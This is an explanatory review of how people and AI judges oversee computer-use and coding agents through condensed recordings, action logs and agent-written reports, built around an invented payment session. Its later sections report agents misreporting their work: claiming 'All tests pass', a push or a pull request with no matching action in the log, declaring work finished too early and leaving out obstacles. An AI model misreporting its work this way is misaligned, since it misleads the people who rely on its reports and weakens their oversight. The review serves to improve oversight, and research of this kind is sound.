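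Most of these experiments used separate still images. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) used a changing display, which is closer to a recording. Participants watched 35 discs that kept changing colour and pressed a key whenever one turned a particular green for two seconds. They missed a larger share of the targets when there were 10 in 15 minutes than when there were 60. In a second experiment, participants looked for a common and a rare kind of target at once, and they still missed a larger share of whichever kind was rarer. By analogy, a reviewer who keeps finding harmless typos may be no better prepared to spot a wrong payment. A later experiment in the series also tested alertness with occasional flashes and found no difference in alertness between sessions with frequent and rare targets, which counts against inattention as the whole explanation.

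### Forty minutes is a long time to watch

Attention also falls with time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for an occasional double step, and they detected fewer after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Researchers still disagree about whether people become less able to see the signals, become less willing to report them or stop looking. In Mackworth's work, a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be more attentive had no effect.

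The decline seems to be worst when there is little to find. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), people monitored moving dots for about 30 minutes in each of two conditions and pressed a button when a dot failed to turn away from the centre. When half of the relevant dots needed a response, misses fell from 29% to about 17% as people got used to the task. When only 6% did, misses rose from 40% to as much as 76%. The 6% condition had only two targets in each two-minute block, so its individual percentages are rough, but the miss rates in the two conditions clearly moved in opposite directions.

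A person watching the payment session at normal speed would watch for 40 minutes, with perhaps three things to find. The direction of these results probably applies to that person, but the percentages don't. Recordings should be harder than the laboratory's coloured discs, because people in the laboratory knew exactly what a target looked like and a reviewer of payments doesn't.

Reviewers can also pause and go back, which most of these participants could not do. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses of rare targets were hasty responses, which people corrected when the experiment let them. A rewind button may prevent some errors of this kind, but it is less likely to help a reviewer who saw the wrong amount and didn't realize it was wrong.

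A three-minute condensed view ends long before attention would normally fade. But an employee who reviews 15 of them in a row is again watching for 45 minutes, and nearly everything on the screen will be correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions gradually stop paying attention to them. Fatigue is also a concern for doctors who read long recordings from swallowed cameras. Judging by Mackworth's results, a break partway through the queue would help the employee more than a reminder to concentrate.

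## What is lost when software picks the frames that look important?

Whether a shorter view helps a tired reviewer depends on what it includes, which software usually chooses. Most of this software keeps frames where much of the screen has changed or frames that seem relevant to the task. Choosing frames by how much has changed tends to lose small details, such as a wrong digit. Choosing them by relevance can keep those details but tends to lose whatever the task didn't ask for, such as the archived supplier.

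Most of the evidence comes from AI judges, models that read a session recording and decide whether the agent succeeded. No study seems to have measured how often human reviewers miss errors because they see only frames chosen in these ways.

### Keeping a frame when the screen changes

In the simplest version, the software keeps the first frame and compares each later frame with the last one it kept. It counts the pixels whose colour has changed by more than a small tolerance. If the count passes a threshold, say 1% of the screen, the software keeps the new frame. Otherwise it discards it.

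Suppose the agent in the payment session works on a 1920 × 1080 screen, which has 2,073,600 pixels. The accounting program displays the wrong amount as 1,580.00, in digits about 10 pixels wide and 16 pixels tall. The six digits cover about 960 pixels, or 0.05% of the screen. The 1% threshold is 20,736 pixels, so the agent could fill in 21 fields of this size without reaching it. Loading a new page might change 60% of the screen, or more than 1.2 million pixels. The condensed view would therefore include the page loads and leave out the typing.

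A threshold of 0.04% would be low enough to catch the amount. But a 100 × 30 pixel button that changes colour when the mouse passes over it changes 3,000 pixels, three times as many as the amount does. At that threshold, the view would fill up with frames of highlighted buttons and opening menus and would no longer be short.

The rule also cannot favour a wrong amount over a right one, because it treats the two almost identically at any threshold. The figures 1,580.00 and 1,850.00 differ in two digits, or at most 320 pixels (0.015% of the screen), and the software never compares them because the right amount is not on the form.

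Some software measures structural similarity instead of counting pixels. It compares small windows of the two frames for brightness, contrast and pattern. For a window x in one frame and the matching window y in the other, the score is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is how much the brightness varies within it, and σₓᵧ is how closely the two windows vary together. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1. The software averages the scores over the whole screen and keeps the frame if the average falls below a threshold such as 0.98.

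Averaging again hides small differences. With windows 11 pixels square, only about 0.09% touch the payment amount. Even if all of those scored zero, the average would still be 0.999.

Software that picks frames by how much the screen changes does better with the "repeat monthly" box. Opening the payment form changes most of the screen, so the software keeps a frame of the newly opened form, which shows the box already ticked.

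To help show the amount, the software could also keep the last frame before a page load that passes the threshold, instead of the first frame after it. That frame would usually show the completed form, including the 1,580.00, and the condensed view would stay the same length. The amount would still be missing if the agent had scrolled it out of sight before submitting.

### Messages that vanish and pages that have not loaded

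When the stray click archives the supplier, the program might display "Supplier archived" for three seconds in a box of 300 × 60 pixels. That is 18,000 pixels, or 0.9% of the screen, just under the 1% threshold. The supplier's row also disappears from the list, and the rows below it move up. This could push the number of changed pixels over the threshold if the supplier was near the top of a long list, but it might not if the supplier was near the bottom.

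The software can only choose among frames that the recorder saved. A recorder that saves a frame every two seconds will capture a three-second message at least once, but it has a 50% chance of capturing a one-second message. If the recorder takes one screenshot per step, either message could appear and vanish between screenshots.

When a page loads slowly, the largest change often comes when the old page disappears, so the software may keep a blank page or a loading symbol. The text that fills in afterwards may change too little of the screen to trigger another frame. Waiting until the screen has stopped changing avoids this, but a message that appears only briefly may be gone by then, and a page with a moving advertisement may never stop changing.

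Recordings also differ in whether a step's screenshot shows the screen before or after the action. If it was taken before, the frame attached to "click Pay" shows the payment form, not the confirmation. VeriCUA, the checking system by Sun and colleagues, tracks this timing and accepts a frame from before an action as evidence of what the agent meant to do, but not as evidence that the action worked. A person looking at keyframes could easily see the completed form and assume the payment went through.

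### Looking for change in small patches

Software can avoid the averaging problem by looking for change in one small part of the screen at a time. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, built an AI judge called ExeVRM that works this way. It receives the user's instruction and one screenshot per step, up to 100, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. So many sharp screenshots take up a lot of memory, and most of what they show is toolbars and background that never change. ExeVRM therefore divides each screenshot into patches and discards the redundant ones by two methods:

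- Temporal pruning compares each patch with the last one kept from the same position on the screen. It discards the new patch if the two are almost identical, with a similarity above 0.9999 out of 1.
- Spatial pruning joins neighbouring patches that look alike and discards any joined area of more than 40 patches, such as a blank background.

ExeVRM uses 880 patches per 1280 × 720 screenshot, so each patch is about 32 pixels square. The payment amount takes up only 0.05% of the screen, but it would fill about a fifth of the two patches it falls across, so a change to it would be hard to overlook at that scale.

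Song and colleagues tested the smaller of their two models with each method alone and with both together. They did not report the last column below, but it follows from their results because about half of the 789 test sessions were successful.

| Pruning method | Accuracy | Successful sessions accepted | Failed sessions wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial only | 77.6% | 72.6% | about 16% |
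| Temporal only | 80.3% | 79.3% | about 18% |
| Both | 80.1% | 82.5% | about 22% |

Song and colleagues suspect that spatial pruning sometimes discards faint but decisive details. The low acceptance rate for successful sessions fits this, because a judge that isn't shown the proof of success will reject good work. But the same judge also accepted the fewest failed sessions, so this test gives no sign that spatial pruning hid errors in particular. With both methods, the judge accepted more successful sessions and more failed ones.

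Sharper images had a similar effect. When the larger model used 720p screenshots with pruning instead of 360p screenshots, it accepted 87.7% of successful sessions, up from 80.5%. The extra detail apparently did not help it detect failures, since it still wrongly accepted about 17% or 18% of them.

The test provides little evidence about small mistakes in otherwise competent sessions. For about three-quarters of the benchmark, the researchers created failures by pairing a successful recording with an instruction it didn't match. The remaining quarter contained real agent failures but covered only ten tasks. On that quarter, the larger ExeVRM was right 82.5% of the time, slightly behind Seed-2.0 Pro, a general-purpose model that scored 85.1% without special training for this job.

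### Scoring each frame for relevance

Selection by relevance begins with the task instead of the screen. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, developed an AI judge of this kind, called WebJudge, to check agents' work on live websites. One of their test tasks was to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 and sort them by highest price. WebJudge handles such a task in three steps:

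1. An AI model lists the key points that the instruction states, such as the range of years and the sorting order. Its instructions tell it not to add anything that the task leaves unstated.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 for how necessary it is to judging the task. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict of success or failure.

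In that task, the agent Operator set the year range to 2001 to 2012. The error takes up a few pixels, but the year filter is one of the key points, so a frame that shows the filter should score well. Since 57.7% of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, scoring frames by key points has a real advantage over counting pixels.

The payment forms would probably score well too, because the user asked the agent to enter payments. A view of the completed forms would show the wrong amount and also the "repeat monthly" box, since it is on the form.

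Human annotators checked six agents on 300 tasks, and WebJudge agreed with 83.6% to 87.0% of their verdicts, depending on the models it used. For comparison, two experts agreed with each other on 89.3% of verdicts in a separate set of web tasks.

But the agreement rate doesn't show how many failed runs WebJudge passes. The annotators judged 61.3% of Operator's runs successful. WebJudge, using GPT-4o, judged 71.8% successful and disagreed with the annotators on 18.2% of the runs. It must have wrongly passed about 14% of all runs and wrongly failed about 4%. Since only 38.7% of the runs were failures, WebJudge passed more than a third of them. With o4-mini, agreement on Operator's runs was only two points higher, at 83.7%, but the share of failures that WebJudge passed fell to about 17% by the same calculation.

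It is unclear how many of those misses came from the choice of screenshots. WebJudge could have discarded the decisive frame, or kept it and misread it. Xue and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 3, so the effect of a stricter one is unknown. A threshold of 4 would shorten the view and would presumably lose some frames that matter.

Scoring each screenshot separately can also miss frames that matter only when compared with another frame. The software could keep the form with 1,580 in it and drop the invoice that shows the amount is wrong.

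### Why side effects drop out

Like other criteria that come from the user's request, WebJudge's key points can miss actions that the user didn't ask for. The model is instructed to score each screenshot on whether it holds information indispensable to the task's success. A screenshot of the suppliers list after the stray click holds no such information, so a model that gives it a low score has followed its instructions correctly. WebJudge would still have the click in its list of actions, but a person who receives only the selected frames would have no record of it.

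The software by Rosset and colleagues looks for such actions in a separate pass, and *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how difficult that is. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents, judging whether each run succeeded and whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. An agent that bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one would get the side-effect label, whether or not it also bought the right one. The label covers actions that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

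The researchers then gave an AI judge the agent's actions and reasoning as text and varied what the judge could see of the final page. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, long-outdated model.

| What the judge saw of the final page | Side effects it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4% | 7.2% |
| A text description | 70.8% | 7.2% |
| A screenshot | 31.9% | 6.6% |
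| Both | 31.9% | 6.5% |

With a screenshot of the final page, the judge flagged fewer than half as many of the side effects as it did without one. It may have treated a tidy final page as a sign that nothing had gone wrong, though Lù and colleagues didn't test this. The text alone wasn't enough either, because 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms. Adding the screenshot seems to have changed how often the judge flagged actions without making it better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

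Neither setting gave the judge a picture of the side effect unless it was visible on the final page, so we can't tell from the results whether a frame showing it would have helped. Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same 1,302 runs, but they report only how well it judged success.

### Choosing the pages behind an answer

Software can also select whatever the agent relied on for its answer. HANSEL, the interface that saved people time in Zhang and colleagues' user study, does this with web pages. It gives an AI model the user's request, the agent's final answer and the steps of the run, grouped by page. The model must find the smallest set of pages someone would need to trace how the agent reached that answer. When the agent fills in a search form over several steps, the model keeps the latest step that shows the completed form. The same rule would be sensible for payments.

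To test the selection, two researchers spent about 20 hours going step by step through 96 runs, which contained 1,177 steps and 497 page visits. They marked 211 of the visits as evidence for the agent's answer, or 2.2 per run. HANSEL selected 227 visits, 54% fewer than the full 497. Its selection included 86.3% of the visits the researchers had marked, and about a fifth of the visits it selected were unmarked.

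A miss rate of 13.7% per page adds up over a session. If each page has the same chance of being missed, independently of the others, the chance that the view contains all 2.2 pages is

0.863^2.2 ≈ 0.72

About 28% of sessions would then lose at least one page of evidence. This is probably close to the worst case, because HANSEL missed about 29 pages in all, so at most about 29 of the 96 runs (30%) lost a page. If the misses were concentrated in a few difficult runs, the true share is lower.

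Condensed views of longer sessions would be less likely to include all the evidence. If the 12 payment forms were separate pages of evidence and HANSEL missed each one independently at the same rate, the chance of a view with all 12 would be 0.863^12, or 17%. The chance that it included the one form with the wrong amount would still be 86%. This is the show rate for the error, and it matters more than completeness to someone who wants to catch the error. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because software that keeps one payment form will probably keep others that look just like it.

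The 86.3% doesn't cover side effects or abandoned attempts. HANSEL's instructions tell the model to drop failed or abandoned plans, and the researchers also left them out of the marked pages. If HANSEL dropped the page where the agent archived the supplier, the benchmark would count that as correct.

Dropping abandoned attempts is reasonable when the agent is only looking something up. If it searches one shop, finds nothing and tries another, the first search has no lasting effect. Dropping them is riskier when the agent changes real records. An agent might submit a payment, get an error page and enter the payment again. If the first attempt had gone through, the supplier would be paid twice, but a view of only the second attempt would show a normal payment.

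Keeping every abandoned attempt also has drawbacks. Song and colleagues found that ExeVRM was less reliable on long sessions in which the agent tried several things before succeeding, such as clicking on neighbouring spreadsheet cells before finding the right one. The judge could wrongly label this trial and error as failure, and a human reviewer might waste time on it. For payments, a workable compromise would be to drop abandoned searches but keep every attempt that submitted, saved or deleted something.

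The researchers also checked the 532 passages that HANSEL selected for highlighting and found 84% of them valid. Some of the others were not on the page because they came from the model's own reasoning.

### Would it be better to show every frame?

If selection loses evidence, an alternative is to give the judge every screenshot. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with a judge that received every screenshot and one that received only the last. The figures are each judge's average rate of agreement with the human annotators.

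| Screenshots the judge received | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Every screenshot | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Only the last | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Those selected by WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The judge that saw every screenshot did worst. On longer runs by Operator, which often produced more than 100 screenshots, agreement fell markedly for the judges that saw every screenshot or only the last. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high for runs of up to 80 steps.

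The judges also differed in more than the number of images. The one that received every screenshot relied on the agent's final answer, which sometimes contained false claims, and didn't receive the list of actions. Xue and colleagues name those false claims as a main reason for its mistakes. Their comparison is therefore stronger evidence for WebJudge as a whole than for the idea that extra images do harm.

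Song and colleagues found a similar pattern, but their comparison also varied image resolution. Their hardware ran out of memory when they gave a judge every screenshot at 720p, so they reduced the images to 360p. Two judges that saw every screenshot at 360p were less accurate than one that saw a list of actions and only the last screenshot, at 720p. On recordings from Mac and Windows computers, for example, the judges with every screenshot were right 46% to 64% of the time, depending on the method and model, compared with 68% or 69% for the judge with one screenshot.

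None of these judges was very useful on those recordings. Judging from the reported figures, about three-quarters of the sessions were successful, so a judge that accepted every session would have been right about 75% of the time. ExeVRM scored 89% to 90% on recordings from the same kinds of computer, but half of the sessions in its test were successful, and it had also been trained for the task. Its higher score therefore can't be attributed to better frames alone.

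The reduced images illustrate a choice that any condensed view has to make between showing more frames and keeping each one readable. On the payment screen, a digit 10 pixels wide and 16 tall shrinks to about 3 by 5 pixels at 360p, too small to tell a 5 from an 8 reliably. In a grid of 60 thumbnails, the wrong amount would likewise be present but too small for a human reviewer to read. Even with HANSEL's much smaller selection, six of the 14 people in the user study said they opened pages in a separate browser because the embedded ones were too small to read, though two of the six partly blamed the remote connection.

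More images can also help if they are legible. When Sun and colleagues gave a simple AI judge increasing numbers of frames from the end of each recording, its accuracy improved on difficult recordings but changed only modestly overall. Fewer frames are therefore not always better, and the case for selection is that it directs limited attention to the frames that matter.

### Going back for another frame

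VeriCUA selects frames step by step. It first looks over the recording and turns the instruction into a list of requirements. It then picks a frame to inspect, enlarges part of it or reads its text if necessary, and uses what it finds to decide where to look next. It searches forward through the recording for evidence that the agent met the requirements and backward for evidence that the agent didn't. By default it makes up to three passes, and it counts a requirement as met only if every completed pass finds direct evidence for it.

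One case shows why the order of inspection matters. An agent had to choose a park, and its answer read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of the three simpler judges passed the session, while VeriCUA found the map. A view of the last ten frames would have left the map out. Software that scored every frame for relevance might not have singled it out either, because the closer park matters only once the agent has picked a different one.

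In another case, an agent edited and exported an image. All three simpler judges accepted the finished export, but VeriCUA opened a preview frame that showed the text at the top instead of in the centre.

Sun and colleagues compared the four judges on 1,019 recordings that people had labelled, including 284 difficult ones. All four used the same AI model.

| Frames the judge inspected | Accuracy on difficult recordings | Accuracy on all recordings |
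|---|---|---|
| The last 3 | 57.4% | 82.2% |
| Up to 6, including the first and last | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| Up to 8 | 65.7% | 80.2% |
| Chosen during the check (VeriCUA) | 70.4% | 87.2% |

VeriCUA's advantage on difficult recordings is substantial, although its rules for weighing evidence probably contributed as well as its choice of frames. The advantage is less certain on the full set, where another simple judge, which read the last five frames with the same AI model, scored 87.0%, almost the same as VeriCUA. When that judge used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the difficult recordings. A stronger model given only five frames can evidently make up for much of what a weaker model gains by searching for frames.

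Searching also made VeriCUA process about ten times as much text and image data per recording as the three simpler judges combined. It still can't find anything the recorder didn't save. On recordings from one set of web tasks, it failed to settle 23% of the sessions and instead made a quick judgement from the last five frames and the agent's log.

The search may be most useful for deciding which sessions a person should review. On the difficult recordings, the quick judgement labelled 185 sessions as failures, and about 80% of those labels were correct. The search confirmed 54 of the labels, and 89% of those 54 were correct. A reviewer who started with the 54 confirmed sessions would see few false alarms, but only about a third of the failures that the quick judgement had correctly identified.

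VeriCUA would probably still miss the archived supplier. For recordings, its instructions tell the model to list only the task's requirements for the final result and to ignore the steps the agent took. A list based on a request to enter 12 payments is unlikely to include "Leave the other suppliers alone".

Sun and colleagues use stricter instructions when VeriCUA can inspect the device itself after the agent has finished. Under these instructions, a request for one video means exactly one new video. In one test, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one, and reported that it had finished. Two simpler checkers accepted the result, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. Similarly, in the payment session, comparing the list of active suppliers before and after the agent's work would reveal the missing supplier even if the software kept no frame of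 the stray click.

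## Can labels and timelines built from the agent's own log be trusted?

A condensed view may give the reviewer a list of steps or a written summary instead of frames. A timeline built from the action log reliably shows which commands the agent issued, but not what those commands did. The agent's labels and closing report are less reliable than the timeline, because the agent can write that something happened when it didn't. For example, researchers who compared coding agents' reports with their logs found an agent that reported passing tests in a session where it had run none.

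Software could link each claim to its evidence, or list what changed in the system instead of what the agent did. Both ideas are promising, but there is little evidence so far that either helps people catch more errors.

### What each record leaves out

Products often combine the action log, the agent labels and the final report in one display, and readers may not be able to tell which one a line came from. "Type into Email field" on Steel's timeline looks almost the same as "entering email address" in a Mastra caption, but the first describes recorded typing and the second explains what the agent is doing.

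Here is what each record might contain for the three errors in the invented payment session.

| Error | Action log | Agent label | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent types 1,580 instead of 1,850 | "Type 1580" | "Enter invoice amount" | "Entered 12 payments" |
| A stray click archives a supplier | "Click at 1412, 388" | "Open supplier details" | No mention |
| The "repeat monthly" box stays ticked | No entry | No label | No mention |

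The log entry for the stray click is accurate but nearly useless without a screenshot, because it doesn't show that the click landed on "Archive". If the software also stored the button's name, as some does, the entry would read "click Archive" and the log would be the best of the three records for finding this error. It still wouldn't show whether the supplier was gone or whether the program had asked for confirmation first.

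The log has no entry for the ticked box or any other omission, or for anything the page does by itself. For example, a browser might fill in an old bank account number, or the accounting program might switch the currency when the agent selects a foreign supplier. In either case, the payment would be wrong even though the log was complete.

Agent labels have a different weakness because they usually describe what the agent meant to do. If the agent clicked "Archive" while trying to open the supplier's details, it will probably label the click as opening the details. That label is worse than bare coordinates because it gives the reviewer a reason not to check. Labels are also poor at exposing a misread invoice, since an agent that misreads the figure as 1,580 will describe its entry as correct.

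The final report in the table is accurate, because the agent did enter 12 payments, but it omits all three errors. A report can also describe a result that never happened, and the only evidence against it in the log may be a missing entry, such as a click on "Submit". A reviewer will notice the gap only if they know which entry should be there.

### Three items in the trace, two in the cart

In the first of the Magentic-UI studies, a participant believed a false description of what was in an online shopping cart. The task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown, and the participant also added garlic puffs and fries to the order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the text on the screen listed all three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two.

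The participant could have checked the browser or the screenshots linked from the text. A text-only condensed view would have kept the false statement and removed both ways of checking it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this text a log, but it includes descriptions and summaries as well as commands. This could explain the error, although they don't give a cause. If the agent clicked "Add to cart" three times and one click failed, a log of three clicks would be correct. A description saying that the agent added three items would be wrong, because it would report a failed attempt as a success.

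A single case like this shows that such errors happen but not how often.

### How much of the work reaches the final report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes a much larger comparison. It covers 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, and the agents issued 355,942 commands. For each session, it compares the agent's stated plan, its command log and its final message, which is treated as its report.

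They measured how much of the log the report left out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

An AI model split each report into claims. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules matched it to an action in the log, and a model handled most of the other claims. On average, the reports omitted 90.6% of the agents' actions.

A summary has to leave things out. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

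The payment session shows that the omission rate is a poor measure of a report's quality. "I entered 12 payments" is one claim, so it would match one of the 120 steps, and omission would be 99%. If the agent listed every payment separately, with its supplier and amount, omission would still be 90%. So a report that would satisfy most reviewers would score about the same as the average report in the study.

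The figure is probably also too high because developers often make several requests in one session. The final message may cover only the last request, while the log covers all of them. Work that the agent described in an earlier message would then count as omitted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in a larger collection that overlaps with the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Claude Code was the agent in 83% of their sessions.

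Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list against the log with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions on the model's list + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The average was 0.20, so a reader with only the report could reconstruct little of the session. But the score depends heavily on the report's length. If a report described four of 59 actions and the model listed exactly those four, F1 would be 8 ÷ 63, or 0.13, so a short report could score below the average without containing any mistakes.

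A reviewer needs to know whether the missing 90% includes anything consequential. Pattern matching might help find out. In the study, about 0.3% of the commands (1,148) matched a pattern for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how many of these commands the agents mentioned, and that number would be more useful than the overall 9.4%. There was only about one such command for every five sessions, so a condensed view could list them all and add almost no reading time.

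A sparse report was also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

### Reports that lean towards the plan

A report could be short and still be a fair sample of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested for one way in which it might not be, which is that the agent describes what it planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, including reading, writing and executing, and calculated a "repair" score:

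repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ number of actions in the report

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions appear in the plan in that order, but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

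The researchers also measured divergence, the extent to which the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of actions in the plan

In the example, two of the three planned actions took place in order, so divergence is 0.33. The average in the study was 0.36.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was zero, and the score was positive in 39% of sessions. Agents' reports therefore did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose by about 0.08 for each 0.1 increase in divergence. Where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. This held after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of all three records.

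Some of that rise follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned action in the planned order. Any series of actions that the report shares with the plan must then also be in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The positive scores at high divergence are better evidence than the slope, because the formulas don't require them to be positive.

If the finding is right, summaries are least faithful to the log in sessions where the agent did something unplanned, which is a problem for reviewers who use a summary to decide whether to look further. But the measure is too coarse to detect wrong values. If an agent plans to enter 1,850, enters 1,580 and reports that it entered the amount, the action type is the same in all three records and the repair score is zero.

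### Claims with no action behind them

The clearest evidence of false or unfounded reports comes from a small check by hand. The researchers took 99 claims that their rules had failed to match and looked through each session's log for an action that supported the claim. They found one for 36 of the claims and none for the other 63. Three of the unsupported claims were these:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
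|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no command to run a test |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no command to upload the changes |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands to inspect an automated test run, but none to create a pull request (a proposal to merge code) |

Other reports gave totals that nobody could confirm from the log, such as 39 modified files in a session with a handful of edits.

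The 63 out of 99 is not a general error rate for agents' reports, because the sample left out the claims that were easiest to match and the researchers chose it to include a range of verdicts from their AI model. A missing action also doesn't prove that a claim is false, since the developer could have uploaded the changes or run the tests personally. But a reviewer who reads "All tests pass" will assume that the agent ran the tests, which it had not done in that session.

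The AI model did badly at the same job. It judged 66 of the 99 claims supported and agreed with the human verdict on only 55. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model judged a claim supported and the human coder did not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. The model's leniency would tend to make omission look less common than it was, a bias in the opposite direction to the other two problems with that figure.

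This failure matters outside the study because an obvious way to make agents' reports safer is to have another model check them against the log. A checker as lenient as this one would approve many claims that deserved a closer look.

All these sessions involved coding agents, and checking reports from computer-use agents may be harder. A coding agent's command usually names what it does, so a reader can check whether the agent pushed its code by searching the log for "push". A list of clicks and coordinates can't be searched this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for recordings of other kinds of agent to repeat their study on, but one collection contained actions and coordinates without any text from the agent, and they did not process another in time. There seems to be no comparable figure for computer-use agents.

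### Misreports that developers noticed

Tang and colleagues used an AI model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. After a second pass to remove poorly supported cases, they had 16,118 episodes. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming too early that something was finished or working.

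In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature was complete. The agent described a full review and said all ten parts were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it.

In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. For example, it might report that it had met a requirement when the conversation showed otherwise. This combination is especially awkward for a reviewer because the summary may be wrong about something the user cared enough to spell out.

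The 22.6% is a share of episodes that developers complained about, not of sessions or reports. It excludes misreports that nobody noticed, which matter most to someone who relies on a condensed view. It also isn't fully independent of the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because more than a quarter of the sessions came from a public collection that study also used.

Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Problems of all kinds became less frequent over that period, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents misreported their work more often. When the researchers analyzed code editors and command-line tools separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in editors, and command-line sessions grew in number over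 time.

Newer models still have this problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

If one invoice in the payment session wouldn't open, the agent might reuse the previous month's amount and report that it had entered 12 payments, without mentioning the problem. The log would contain the failed attempt to open the file, but a reviewer would have no reason to search for it.

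OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Asking an agent to list everything that went wrong takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the reviewer would still depend on the agent's account and could not tell what was missing from the list.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A stronger remedy is to attach evidence to each claim, so that the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's account. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that captures a coding session and then does this. Ordinary software copies the messages, commands and results without interpreting them. An AI model then groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and draws labelled links between them. One link might show that a command produced a file, another that a test checked it, and another that the result supports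 a claim in the final report. A reviewer can start from the claim and follow the links back to the original record.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The final status listed one passing test run. The linked records showed that the agent had first tested the main function, then added a safeguard for missing nodes and tested that separately. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behaviour, which would not be clear from "tests pass" alone.

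The model that draws the links is the weak point. Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. The lenient model in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a very similar task, so a link marked "supports" shouldn't reassure anyone who hasn't opened it. Kim and colleagues did not report how often the links were correct or test whether people found more errors with LEDGER than without it.

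In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself writes the links as it writes its answer. The agent answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and web search. For every sentence, it must name the tool result it relied on, identify the relevant part, and state whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from it. For a question about when a manufacturer in a picture had entered motorcycle racing, for example, it linked the manufacturer's name to a description of the image and the year to a web search.

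During training, a correct answer earned a reward only if every link passed checks that the tool result existed, that it contained the cited part, and that the cited part supported the sentence. On 2,550 test questions, the trained agent reached 93.6% on the study's measure of traceability, up from 77.5% before this stage of training. It answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same underlying model trained to use the tools without links.

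Training an agent to cite its evidence may therefore improve its work as well as its reports. But the gap between 93.6% and 78.2% implies that some answers were traceable and wrong. The agent can accurately quote a result from a search for the wrong thing, just as it can accurately copy 1,580 from the wrong invoice. Yu and colleagues used an AI judge to assess the links, and their tests involved no human reviewers.

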